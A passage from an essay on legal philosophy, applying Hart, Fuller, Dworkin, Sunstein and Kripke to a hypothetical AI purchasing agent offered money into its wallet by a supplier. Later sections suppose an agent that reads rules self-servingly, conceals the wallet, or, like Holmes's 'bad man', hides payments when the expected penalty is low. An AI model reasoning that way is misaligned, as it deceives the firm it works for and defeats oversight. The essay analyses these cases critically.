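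One way out is to forecast what the authority would say if it were sober, well informed and careful in applying the rule. That deals with the drunken scorer, but it makes the rule the standard for his rulings again, and forecasting them becomes only a way to find out what the rule requires. The other way out is to accept the odd result, because an agent whose colleagues will treat a ruling as final needs to know what the ruling will be, whether or not it is a mistake. That seems right as advice about planning, but it doesn't follow that the agent should call a mistaken ruling a correct application of the rule. An agent that couldn't tell the difference would never have grounds for an appeal.

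### Hart's concession

The scorer can be wrong because the scoring rule has a settled core. Hart agrees that the rule also has an open fringe, where the scorer has to choose. In the fringe of legal rules, he says, "individuals can only predict how courts will decide and adjust their behaviour accordingly". The wallet payment lies in the fringe, so the objection that the authority can make plain mistakes has much less force against an agent that tries to predict the board's decision.

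But Hart accepts prediction only as a method, whereas the prediction criterion is a claim about what makes a classification correct. On his account, people in the fringe can do no more than predict, because the rule doesn't dictate an answer there. If the board could reasonably decide either way, a successful forecast shows that the agent understood the board, not that the payment had already broken the rule. The board itself can't use the method, because its members would get nowhere if each tried to decide the case by forecasting the board's decision. Holmes didn't expect judges to decide cases by prediction either, and complained that they neglected their duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage".

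Hart also explains why such predictions succeed. Anyone can reliably predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally, because she accepts the rules of chess as a standard for her own moves. Anyone who knows this can also predict her moves in positions that have never occurred before. Predicting court decisions likewise relies on knowing that judges treat legal rules as standards to follow. Hart says this is mostly true where the rule is clear, and true to a varying degree where it is open.

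To predict the board's decision, a purchasing agent would have to work out what the board thinks the gifts rule is for and which past decisions it would find similar. An agent that extended the rule by its own reasoning would have to answer much the same questions. The two methods would give different results only when the agent expected the board to reject the answer the agent thought was best supported. For example, the agent might conclude that the payment benefits only the firm, but expect the board to forbid it because its members distrust cryptocurrency. Under the prediction criterion, the agent should then classify the payment as forbidden.

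### Forecasting real courts

Computer scientists have tried for years to build programs that forecast court decisions, as Holmes's lawyer did from experience. This work is called legal judgment prediction, but most of the programs don't forecast anything. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (7%) did. A common fault was to give the program text from the final judgment, which includes the verdict. Programs that did forecast decisions were much less accurate.

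More recent work still often starts from finished judgments. Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, built an Arabic dataset from the judgments of Saudi commercial courts. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) covers the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A program is given the facts and claims of a case and has to determine whether the claimant won, lost or partly won, or whether the case ended in some other way. The researchers removed explicit statements of the outcome, so they call the task prediction, though they acknowledge a debate about whether "classification" would be the better word. The facts still come from a decided case, and the tribunal may have described them in a way that supports its conclusion, which is a description that a worker considering a claim doesn't have.

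Even the outcome of a decided case can require interpretation. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which also uses Employment Tribunal cases, annotators had to record the substance of the outcome, regardless of the tribunal's wording. If they couldn't tell from the judgment whether a claimant had won on the merits or on a procedural point, they had to record a win on the merits. The ground truth for such a program therefore depends partly on the choices of whoever wrote the annotation instructions.

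In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. At each filing, their model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, the plaintiff would lose, or the parties would settle. To limit the model to what was on record while each case was pending, they removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each filing, the model also looked up the most similar cases that courts had already resolved and how often plaintiffs had won them. This comparison was the strongest predictor.

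The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases in the sample, so always forecasting a loss would have been correct 44% of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was correct in 95–97% of cases. This supports the prediction view, since someone using the model could act on its confident forecasts and treat the others with care. Tort cases, which concern wrongs such as negligence, were the most predictable. Business, property and intellectual-property disputes were among the least predictable, as were cases that involved companies. A dispute over a supplier's payment to a retailer's software would belong to this less predictable group.

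Details about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts in predictable cases but added little in unpredictable ones. The forecasts also didn't become more certain as the record grew, once Lera and colleagues took the length of the case into account. One might expect something similar from Hart's account of the open fringe, since a closer look at the toy car doesn't settle whether it is a vehicle. But a lawsuit can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to open texture, such as conflicting witnesses or a defendant who might settle. Lera and colleagues call a case hard if nobody can confidently forecast its outcome from the record. A case that no existing rule or earlier decision plainly settles could therefore be easy in their sense if everyone knew the judge's opinions.

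The figures also probably overstate how well a model would predict decisions about unprecedented conduct. The model worked mainly by finding similar cases, and the wallet payment has none that involve a software buyer. The retailer's agent could retrieve decisions about human buyers who took money, but to rely on them it would have to assume that the difference between human and software buyers doesn't matter, which is what it needs to find out. The past decisions may also be unrepresentative. Lera and colleagues discuss an economic theory that clear cases tend to settle while doubtful ones go to trial. If employees take only doubtful gifts to the ethics board, its files will contain few of the plain bribes and harmless pens that make up the settled core of the rule.

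Lera and colleagues' model uses some information that would make a poor reason for a decision, such as the judge's record in similar earlier cases and the past win rates of the law firms on each side. A litigant deciding whether to settle should use such information if it improves the forecast. Likewise, if the purchasing agent noticed that the ethics board forbids more payments when a certain member chairs it, an agent following the prediction criterion would classify the wallet payment partly by checking who chairs the next meeting. The forecast might well be accurate, but the agent couldn't give the supplier the chair's name as a reason why the payment breaks the rule.

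## Extending a rule by its purpose, principles and past cases

A buyer who turns down a supplier's money can usually give a reason, such as that buyers have to stay loyal to the firm or that the ethics board once disciplined a colleague for something similar. Lawyers argue in much the same way about cases that a rule's drafters did not foresee. They ask what the rule is for, which principles lie behind it, or how courts decided similar cases. They present the result as what the rule requires, not as a forecast of what a particular judge will do.

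### What a rule is for

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller argued that nobody can apply a rule, even to a plain case, without some idea of its purpose. He was replying to Hart's essay, which discussed a ban on vehicles in the park. As Schauer explains, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's settled core, so that the ban plainly covers a car just because a car is ordinarily called a vehicle.

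Fuller's counterexample was a war memorial made from a truck mounted on a pedestal. The truck still runs perfectly, so it is as ordinary a vehicle as any car. Some residents think it an eyesore and rely on the ban on vehicles to keep it out. But on its pedestal it makes no noise and can't run anyone over, so it isn't obvious why the ban should apply.

Fuller had a different explanation of why a car is an easy case. A noisy car has to stay out whether the town wanted a quiet park or a safe one, so people can exclude it "without thinking" about which purpose is the right one. On this account, a case is easy when all the likely purposes of a rule lead to the same result.

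Fuller then imagined a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could still free the passenger and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law, by reading "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out to spend the night. The law's obvious target is a man who lies across a bench and keeps weary passengers on their feet.

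This reading narrows the law to free the passenger, which few people would object to, and widens it to fine the man with the blanket. He could fairly complain that he knew the law and had stayed awake. That complaint has less force when an agent is only deciding what to do itself. If the purchasing agent widens the gifts rule, it turns down money it could have taken, and nobody is fined. But if it narrows the rule, it gives itself a permission that the firm may never have meant to give.

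Fuller's most general argument uses an unfinished sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to …". If the missing words are "the head nurse", the rule concerns improvements in patients' health, perhaps because the hospital needs their beds. If they are "the Town Planning Authority", it concerns improvements to land or buildings. Without the ending, readers can't identify even a settled core of meaning for "improvement". Fuller concluded that they have to put themselves in the drafters' position and ask what harm the rule is meant to prevent or what good it is meant to do.

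The example shows that readers need to know a rule's setting, but it is weaker evidence that they need to know its purpose every time they apply it. Someone who knows that the reports go to town planners can tell that a new garage is an improvement without knowing what the planners do with the reports. She would need to know the purpose to decide a harder case that Fuller mentions, a house so monstrous that it lowers the value of its land.

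### Two purposes for the gifts rule

If the retailer's gifts rule is meant either to keep buyers loyal to the firm or to prevent private enrichment, Fuller's account explains why some cases were easy. Under either purpose, the rule forbids a buyer to take a supplier's money for a holiday but allows a buyer to negotiate a discount.

If the purpose is to prevent private enrichment, the rule allows the wallet payment, because only the firm's own work would benefit.

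If the purpose is loyalty, the rule probably forbids the payment, because the payment gives the agent a reason to renew that is unrelated to the price or quality of the goods. An agent that does its job better with more computing time might come to favour suppliers who pay for some. It might, for example, renew a contract that costs the firm £50,000 too much to get £10,000 worth of computing. The firm would lose as much as if a human buyer had renewed the contract in exchange for a holiday.

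A rule meant to prevent private enrichment can also forbid a gift that a rule meant to protect loyalty would allow. Suppose a supplier that is closing down gives its old coffee machine to a human buyer. He gains privately, but the supplier has no more contracts to win, so the gift can't affect his choices. Neither purpose, then, is just a stricter version of the other.

The rule's wording gives mixed evidence about which purpose the firm had. The word "personal" suggests that loyalty was not the only concern, because a donation to a buyer's favourite charity could sway her as easily as cash. But the rule covers only employees who buy, which would be odd if the firm cared only about private enrichment, since a driver or an accountant could also enrich himself at a supplier's expense.

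Each purpose can also be stated more or less generally. The firm might have wanted to stop buyers from taking payments it had not approved, to make them choose suppliers on merit, or to get itself the best deal overall. The narrowest aim would rule out the wallet payment. The widest might allow it, if the contract is still the best available once the agent has counted the computing time. Asking the people who wrote the rule might not help, because they would probably have agreed with all three.

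Hart would add that the drafters never settled their aim for a buyer like this one. Fuller can reply that an interpreter doesn't need to find a decision the drafters made, only to ask what somebody who adopted such a rule could sensibly have wanted. That is a fair reply, but two sensible people may answer differently, and then each is partly supplying the purpose she claims to find.

### When the wording and the purpose conflict

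Schauer raises a different objection in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs because dogs annoy the customers. The ban excludes a quiet dog that would annoy nobody, and it fails to exclude other nuisances. A waiter who admitted every quiet dog and removed every noisy customer would serve the ban's purpose perfectly, but the words "no dogs" would make no difference to what he did. Schauer concludes that a rule which always yields to its purpose is no longer a rule. The ban works as a rule only if it gives the waiter a reason to turn away the quiet dog too.

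People accept some bad results from rules because rules are predictable and because they don't trust everyone to judge each case well. The retailer has reason to distrust its buyers' judgment. A buyer who has just been offered money is badly placed to judge whether it would affect his loyalty, and a rule that let him take it whenever he felt sure of his loyalty would hardly restrain him. The same applies to an AI agent, particularly one that is good at thinking of purposes its preferred action would serve.

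Fuller would reply that once the purpose has gone there is no rule left to obey, because the words have no meaning without it. But his own example of a truck used as a war memorial counts against this. It is puzzling only because everyone can see that a truck is a vehicle before they ask what the ban is for. Otherwise they would notice no conflict between the wording and the purpose.

A better reply is that courts can make some exceptions to a rule without making one whenever someone asks. In an old story told by lawyers, a law in Bologna severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but the judges did not apply it to a barber who had opened a patient's vein there. A court can make an exception for the barber and still apply the law to a man who claims that he drew blood in a good cause. Schauer himself describes decision-makers who presume that a rule's wording governs, but set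 it aside when the reasons against it are especially strong. Each legal system chooses how readily to do so, and experimenters have since given similar choices to lay people and language models.

Schauer's objection also applies only where a rule's wording is clear and its purpose conflicts with that wording. "Personal benefit" doesn't clearly include or exclude the wallet payment, so an agent that consults the rule's purpose there isn't overriding the wording.

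### The murderer's inheritance

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the New York Court of Appeals faced a case where the law's wording was clear but the result of applying it seemed outrageous. Elmer Palmer, aged sixteen, lived with his grandfather and knew he would inherit most of the estate. He also knew his grandfather was thinking of changing the will, so Elmer poisoned him. A court convicted Elmer of murder, but he still claimed the property, and his grandfather's two daughters sued to stop him.

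The will was valid. New York's statutes listed the ways to alter or revoke a will, and murder by a beneficiary was not among them. Judge Earl, who wrote for the majority, admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the property.

Earl argued partly from the statutes' purpose, which was to let people leave their property to those they chose. He thought the lawmakers could never have intended a beneficiary to gain by killing the testator. He quoted an old legal authority's advice that judges imagine the lawmaker in the room, ask him whether he meant to include the case, and give the answer he would have given as "an upright and reasonable man". Judges can do this even if the actual lawmakers never thought about murderous grandsons. But it changes the question, because the imaginary lawmaker's answer will depend on what the judge considers upright and reasonable.

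Earl also relied on fundamental maxims of the common law, including the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. He held that these maxims control the effect of all laws and contracts. Finally, he cited an earlier case in which the US Supreme Court had held that a man who insured someone else's life and then murdered him could not collect the insurance money.

Judge Gray dissented, and one other judge joined him. He sympathised with the daughters but thought the matter did not lie "within the domain of conscience". The legislature had laid down exactly how to revoke a will, which implied there was no other way. If the court took the property from Elmer, it would in effect write a new will for a dead man, possibly in favour of people he would not have chosen, and add to a punishment the criminal law had already fixed. Earl answered that the court was taking nothing from Elmer,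 only preventing him from acquiring property by his crime.

### Fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin made the case famous among philosophers when he used it in *The Model of Rules* (1967) to distinguish rules from principles. On his account, a rule either settles a case or has no bearing on it, whereas a principle has weight, and other considerations can outweigh it. The law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to keep crossing it. The maxim in *Riggs* therefore counted strongly against Elmer but did not decide the case by itself.

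Dworkin's "Hard Cases" (1975) uses a chess tournament to illustrate how a judge should reason from a rule's purpose, principles and past cases. The referee must declare a game forfeit if one player "unreasonably" annoys the other, and a player keeps smiling at his opponent to unnerve him. A dictionary won't settle whether that is unreasonable, so the referee has to ask what sort of game chess is. It is a contest of intellect, but he must work out whether that includes psychological pressure. The players have entered a game with an established character, so they are entitled to the decision that best fits it, even if the referee would prefer a different one.

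Dworkin imagines a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience. Hercules looks for the theory that best justifies his legal system's statutes and past decisions, and uses it to decide the new case. He can reject some past decisions as mistakes, but if he rejects too many, he no longer has a theory of that system. Dworkin also wants him to rely on principles, which concern people's rights, and to leave collective goals to the legislature. Hart and Holmes, by contrast, thought judges could properly weigh social aims in unsettled cases.

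Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises the more developed method of Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986). The judge draws up several theories that could decide the case. She first tests their fit, discarding any that contradict most of the important precedents and any that state no principle of justice. Dworkin's main example concerns a mother who suffered shock after a road accident injured her family. One theory would compensate relatives who were at the scene but not those who heard the news later. The judge rejects it because it does not connect this distinction to any wider moral consideration. She then checks the remaining theories against the rest of the law. If more than one survives, she chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

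The test of fit rules out neither judge's theory in *Riggs*. Gray's theory was that a valid will takes effect unless the testator revokes it in one of the ways the statute lists. This fits the statute's wording and an 1820 Kentucky case, in which the court upheld a will even though a beneficiary had forcibly prevented the testator from destroying it. It fits less well with the insurance case, or with the courts' practice of setting aside wills obtained by fraud. Earl's theory, that a beneficiary can't inherit by murdering the testator, fits the insurance case and the fraud cases. But Earl had to reject a North Carolina decision that gave a widow her share of her husband's estate although she had been an accessory to his murder.

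The choice therefore depends on which theory justifies the law better. Dworkin favoured Earl's approach of reading a statute in light of principles found elsewhere in the law. In his view, the two judges disagreed about what the law already was, so Earl was not repairing a defective statute. Dworkin also held that such disagreements normally have a right answer, a claim many philosophers reject.

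An objection is that judges with different ideas of justice will justify the law differently. Caputo reports that Dworkin accepted much of this. Each judge develops a personal working theory of law, and her decisions may come to be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". The requirement to fit past decisions restrains her, but how much depends on how many there are.

The retailer has only a short rulebook and a few files. Suppose one file holds the old decision against the buyer who banked a supplier's rebate but spent it on the firm. The theory that the rule prevents private enrichment can't explain that decision, because the buyer gained nothing. Suppose the board also cleared a buyer after a supplier rewarded a large order with free training for his whole team. The loyalty theory doesn't easily explain that decision, because the reward could have swayed him. Hercules could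 call either decision a mistake. If the firm also made buyers declare any shares they held in suppliers, the loyalty theory would explain more of its practice, and Hercules would probably forbid the wallet payment. But with only three pieces of evidence, that result would depend mostly on his own view of what makes a firm's rules defensible.

### From case to case

Lawyers often reason from precedents without building a theory of this size. The American legal scholar Edward Levi describes how this works in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948). A court notices that a new case resembles an earlier one, states the rule it finds in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the new one, changing the rule in the process.

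Levi's best-known illustration is the liability of manufacturers to people who did not buy from them directly. In 1852 a New York court held a manufacturer liable for selling mislabeled poison, reasoning that poison is dangerous by nature. Later courts compared other products with the poison and held makers liable for a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, but not for a steam boiler. In 1916 New York's highest court extended the rule to a car with a defective wheel. By then the category of dangerous products covered almost anything that would injure people if made carelessly, though no court had set out to make it so broad.

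A court extended *Riggs* in a similar way 125 years later. *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (New York Appellate Digest, 2014) reports a ruling about a man who stood to receive his victim's estate indirectly, after his wife died. Elmer, in *Riggs*, had claimed directly under his victim's will. The court treated the difference as irrelevant and applied the same principle.

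The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this kind of reasoning as a method in its own right. According to Caputo, he thinks judges should explain decisions by low-level principles, which go no further than the case requires, and apply those principles to the next case. People who disagree about justice can then reach what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements about results. Two members of the retailer's ethics board might both vote to forbid the wallet payment, one because it threatens loyalty and the other because the firm can't audit the wallet, without settling which reason is right. The drawback is that their ruling leaves it unclear whether an agent may accept money in a wallet that the firm can audit.

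Sunstein acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. A judge needs some idea of which similarities matter and can't get it from the cases themselves. The wallet payment resembles the banked rebate because the buyer controls the money, and it resembles the free training because the firm's work benefits. Both comparisons are accurate, so the agent still has to decide which similarity matters.

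Sunstein replies, in part, that general principles are worse than analogies. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a woman in a state institution and compared it to compulsory vaccination. Sunstein thinks Holmes was really reasoning from a sweeping principle about public welfare, which he did not test against the narrower principles that other precedents might support. Sunstein therefore doesn't regard the case as a failure of analogy. He also argues that people's firm judgements about particular cases, once made consistent with one another, may be the only test of truth in law. But in a later article (2001), he conceded that lawyers need some principle to choose between analogies, and cited Dworkin. The concession seems right for unprecedented conduct, because nobody has yet decided whether the new feature matters.

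### Written principles and stored cases in AI training

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, thinks AI developers face the same choice between principles and cases. He set out the idea briefly in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), using Hart and Sunstein, and added Dworkin in a longer 2026 essay.

Caputo compares Dworkin's method with Constitutional AI, a training technique from Anthropic. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text. A second model then picks which of two answers from the first better follows a written list of principles, and the developers use these choices to train the first model towards better answers. Caputo likens learning the patterns in the text to fit, and choosing answers by principle to justification. He admits that the match is loose, because Hercules discards any theory that states no principle of justice, whereas a model in its first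 training stage learns whatever patterns the text contains, including objectionable ones.

Caputo thinks this approach lacks a way to settle what the principles mean. Researchers at Anthropic tried replacing the detailed list with a single general principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. This model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings. But the researchers acknowledged that they had left the AI system to interpret the phrase, and that longer lists gave them finer control. A retailer that trained its agent to "be loyal to the firm" would have the same problem. The agent would behave well in ordinary cases, but nobody could tell in advance whether its idea of loyalty allowed a buyer to hold undisclosed money for the firm's benefit.

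Caputo also thinks the list needs higher-level principles for resolving conflicts among the others. Dworkin's judge, for example, usually respects majority opinion but gives it less weight when serious constitutional rights are at stake. Caputo would train models on such principles, though he says researchers would have to test how best to do it.

The counterpart of Sunstein's method is case-based reasoning, which a team at the University of Washington has proposed for AI systems. The team collected questions from an online legal-advice forum, including one about a legal strategy for a mobile game company. They showed experts several possible AI responses and asked what would change their preferences. An expert might say, for instance, that it would matter if many of the game's players were children. A language model then produced new versions of each case that varied such features, and members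 of the public judged how an AI should respond to them. The team had not yet used the collection to train a model when Caputo described it. (He has since begun working with them.)

Caputo objects that the cases vary only in ways the experts considered important. A model trained on them might learn that a user's age matters, but it would have no guidance about a feature nobody had varied. This is Sunstein's problem about relevant similarity again, and the retailer's files have it too, because every buyer in them is human.

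He therefore proposes a combination in which people choose principles, a language model generates cases that apply them, and the same people say whether each application matches what they meant. If people with different principles agreed about a case, developers could treat the result as an incompletely theorised agreement and train the model on it. This seems a sensible way to make a vague principle more definite, but Caputo reports no experiment that tests it.

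AI models may also apply such methods poorly. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways to borrow methods of legal interpretation for AI systems. They judge that current systems can't yet make the complex moral judgements that good analogies require, or reason well enough to use Dworkin's method, but they expect improvement. They are more hopeful about canons of interpretation, the guidelines lawyers use to read ambiguous texts and decide which sources to consult.

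In his 2024 paper, Caputo also points out that language models tend to produce likely text, so the cases they generate may cluster around the core meaning of a word and miss its edges. If the retailer asked a model for variations on its gifts rule, the model might suggest wine, concert tickets and weekends in Paris. The ethics board could rule on hundreds of these cases without ever considering a buyer that is an AI agent, with a wallet but no private life.

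## Accepting a rule as one's own standard

An agent could work out what the gifts rule requires, from its purpose and the ethics board's files, without intending to follow it. A supplier's lawyer might do the same work to find a bribe that the rule doesn't cover. Hart thought that most members of a society, by contrast, accept its rules as standards for their own conduct, an attitude he called the internal point of view. An agent that accepted the gifts rule in this way might seem better able to handle the wallet payment, because it would care what the rule requires even where no ruling exists and no punishment is likely.

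### The internal point of view

In *Sovereign and Subject*, chapter IV of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains acceptance by comparing rules with habits. Members of a group may mostly go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and the men may mostly take off their hats in church. An observer could record both as regular behaviour. But nobody criticises a member for missing the cinema, while people do criticise a man who keeps his hat on. They think his breach of the rule is a good reason to criticise him, and he usually agrees. People can share a habit without noticing it, but a rule exists only if at least some of them regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group.

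Hart's example is a chess player who moves her queen as other players do and also thinks everyone ought to move it that way. She objects when her opponent doesn't, and admits fault when she makes an illegal move herself.

AI agents may copy a group's habits along with its rules, as they did in the debate experiment. Wynn and colleagues contrast those agents with children, who copy an unnecessary action because they take it for a norm, and copy it less when they see another explanation for it or when copying has drawbacks for them.

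According to Hart, people often feel bound by the rules they accept, but accepting a rule doesn't require any such feeling. On this view, the purchasing agent wouldn't need to have experiences to accept the gifts rule. It would need what Hart calls a "critical reflective attitude", which one might doubt that software can have. But Hart says this attitude shows itself in criticism, self-criticism and demands that others conform, and people can look for all of these in an agent's behaviour.

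In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines an observer who watches a traffic light for a while and learns that cars will probably stop when it turns red. He treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. If he learned enough such regularities, he might live among the drivers without getting into trouble, but he would never understand why they are angry with someone who drives through a red light.

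Hart also distinguishes being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A man who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to, but nobody would say he had an obligation to. Conversely, a man may have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and runs no risk of punishment. It clearly isn't a contradiction to say that he has an obligation but runs no such risk, as it would be if "he has an obligation" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys".

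### The bad man as an insider

In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggests that Hart's "internal" means "internalized". (This is not the Shapiro who wrote about open texture with Roberts.) Readers of Hart often assume that the internal point of view is the view of anyone inside the group. Shapiro points out that Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only because of what courts may do to him, is inside the group too, since he lives under the law and has to decide how to respond to it. Hart objects that Holmes's theory ignores the other insiders, who follow rules because the rules require it.

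People who have little in common can therefore take the external point of view. The bad man takes it, as does the observer at the traffic light. Hart takes it when he describes, as a scholar, which rules other people accept. A person who forecasts court decisions out of curiosity also takes it, but she differs from the bad man because she doesn't use her forecasts to decide what she can get away with.

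People can accept a rule without morally approving of it. Hart says that they may do so out of long-term self-interest, respect for tradition or a wish to do what others do, and that some accept rules they find morally objectionable. Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect her salary. On his reading, acceptance depends on a standing disposition to guide and criticise conduct by the rule, and people can acquire this disposition for any reason. An AI agent that acquired it through training could therefore count as accepting the rule.

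Shapiro also denies that Hart was trying to show why rules give people genuine reasons to act. Every buyer at the retailer might treat the gifts rule as binding, but that wouldn't prove they ought to follow it. Hart wanted to make sense of how people think and talk when they believe they have obligations.

Hart contrasts the bad man with a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. A purchasing agent that accepts the gifts rule is in the same position when the supplier offers to pay into its wallet.

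*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers whether developers should design AI agents to take the internal point of view. The alternative is to rely on sanctions, such as confiscating an agent's assets, disabling it or destroying it, but these are difficult to design well. An agent that accepted the law would, at least in theory, comply even when it faced no sanction. The paper adds that acceptance would arguably affect how the agent complied.

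### The impartial spectator

The bad man needs to know only what consequences the wallet payment might have for him. Someone who accepts the rule asks what it requires of a buyer in her position, and she can ask this about an act that no authority has classified or ever will. Hart's new judge shows how an accepted rule can extend to a new case, because she has authority before anyone has a habit of obeying her.

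Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, described a similar concern with standards that apply even when nobody enforces them. He thought that people naturally dread deserving blame as well as receiving it, and that they judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair-minded and well-informed spectator would see it. Smith's "wise man" identifies so completely with this impartial spectator that he cares little about actual praise and blame. *Love Redirected* finds something of the wise man in Shakespeare's Lord Chief Justice, who had sent the young Prince Henry to prison and has to defend himself once Henry is king. A judge who cared only about avoiding punishment would probably have let the prince go. (Henry accepts the defence and keeps him in office.)

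Accepting the rule therefore has a clear advantage over the bad man's approach. It is less clearly better than asking what the board would say if it were given the case, because an agent that asks this can also classify acts that nobody will report. To do better than that agent, the accepting agent would have to learn from the rule itself how to apply it to a new case.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), presents a puzzle about how a rule could determine its own application to new cases. He found it in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus.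 If the sceptic is right, she should answer 5 to go on as before.

She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle the matter either, because she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and a disposition shows only what she will answer, not what she ought to answer. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. This is awkward for anyone who regards acceptance as a standing disposition, because the disposition to guide and criticise conduct by a rule doesn't determine what counts as following it correctly.

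The sceptic could raise the same problem for the gifts rule. The rule might say that no buyer may control a supplier's money, or that no human buyer may but software may. Every decision in the board's files fits both versions, just as many mathematical functions can fit the same data.

Kripke's own answer appeals to the community. People say the woman means plus if her answers usually agree with theirs, and they correct her if she answers 5. This works for sums because almost everyone answers 125. But nobody at the retailer has yet applied the gifts rule to software, so the purchasing agent has no agreed answer to match.

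John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), argues, following Wittgenstein, that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. Someone who grew up with signposts sees which way one points without forming a theory about it. The sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a rule always requires an interpretation, which would then need a further interpretation to fix its meaning. McDowell also holds that the practice is more than people happening to behave alike, so a walker who turns the wrong way at a signpost has made a mistake and not merely done something unusual.

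Hart says in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that people can follow a rule without thinking about it. An experienced chess player may make a legal move automatically, and a baby may push the same piece to the same square. Only the player is following a rule, because she would cite it if somebody challenged her move.

McDowell's reply works for plain cases. A buyer who knows her job can see that a free holiday is a personal benefit without first interpreting the words. But she can see this because she has learned a practice, and nobody has learned from any practice whether software with a wallet receives a personal benefit. Sensible people at the retailer could hesitate about the wallet payment in a way that nobody seriously hesitates between plus and quus. Answering the sceptic therefore defends the rule's settled applications but leaves open how it applies to cases like this one.

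### Sincere disagreement

Suppose the retailer has two purchasing agents and both accept the gifts rule. One refuses the wallet payment because it reads "personal" as "under one's own control". The other takes the money and reports it to the finance department because it thinks only the firm benefits. Each criticises the other's decision, cites the rule to explain its own and would follow a ruling from the board. Nothing in Hart's account shows that either agent accepts the rule less than the other.

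Hart didn't expect acceptance to prevent such disputes. He imagines a society without courts or officials, in which most people accept the rules. Unless the society was very small, he says, people would argue endlessly about whether someone had broken a rule, because nobody would have the authority to decide. His solution is a "rule of adjudication", which gives someone this authority. Hart thinks the lack of an authoritative decision is much more serious than the lack of official punishment, since many societies appointed judges long before they stopped leaving punishment to individuals.

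Smith's impartial spectator can't settle the agents' dispute either. The agents agree about the facts and neither wants the money for itself, so each can imagine a fair and well-informed spectator who takes its side. To find out what the rule requires, they still have to consider its purpose, its principles and the board's past decisions. The supplier's lawyer could do the same without accepting the rule.

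### Handling a gap

A more modest claim is that accepting a rule affects how an agent behaves when the rule has a gap, even if it doesn't determine what the agent concludes. An agent that accepts the gifts rule will not search for a reading that lets it keep the money. It will tell the firm what it has done, give its reasons and change its behaviour if the board disagrees.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is exploiting a loophole, because the reading that favours it may also be the best one. Checking whether it reads the rules consistently can help. If the agent says it isn't an "employee" when a supplier offers it money, but claims the employee discount when it buys office supplies, it is probably choosing whichever meaning suits it.

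Disclosure is useful but not conclusive evidence. An agent that hides the wallet probably expects the board to object. But an agent might say nothing because it thinks no rule applies, just as a buyer wouldn't normally report a negotiated discount to the ethics board.

Hart thinks the most important sign that someone has applied a rule is that she is ready to cite it to justify her action when challenged. Her behaviour before and afterwards also counts, as does her willingness to criticise her own lapses. He admits that people can pretend to apply a rule. Judges might decide cases by hunch and then pick a rule to justify the result, although he doubts that most do. This worry is greater for a language model, which can write a plausible justification for almost any decision. The reasons it gives are better evidence that it applied the rule if it also follows them when they count against the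 model.

The bad man might do all this too if he were good at predicting other people's reactions. He would know that firms often punish concealment more severely than honest mistakes, so he would disclose the payment and apologise for any error whenever he expected to be caught. But if discovery seemed unlikely, he would take the money and hide it. Suppose the payment is worth £10,000 to him, the penalty is £100,000 and the chance of discovery is 1%. The expected penalty is £1,000, which is less than the payment. He would refuse only if he put the chance of discovery above 10%.

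Another kind of predictor would forecast what the board would say if asked, and follow that answer even when nobody was watching. In most cases it would behave just like an agent that accepted the gifts rule. But it too would have accepted a rule, to do whatever the board would say, and it would use prediction to find out what that rule required. The two agents would differ mainly when the board made an obvious mistake, because the predictor, like a player in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, would have no basis for calling the decision wrong.

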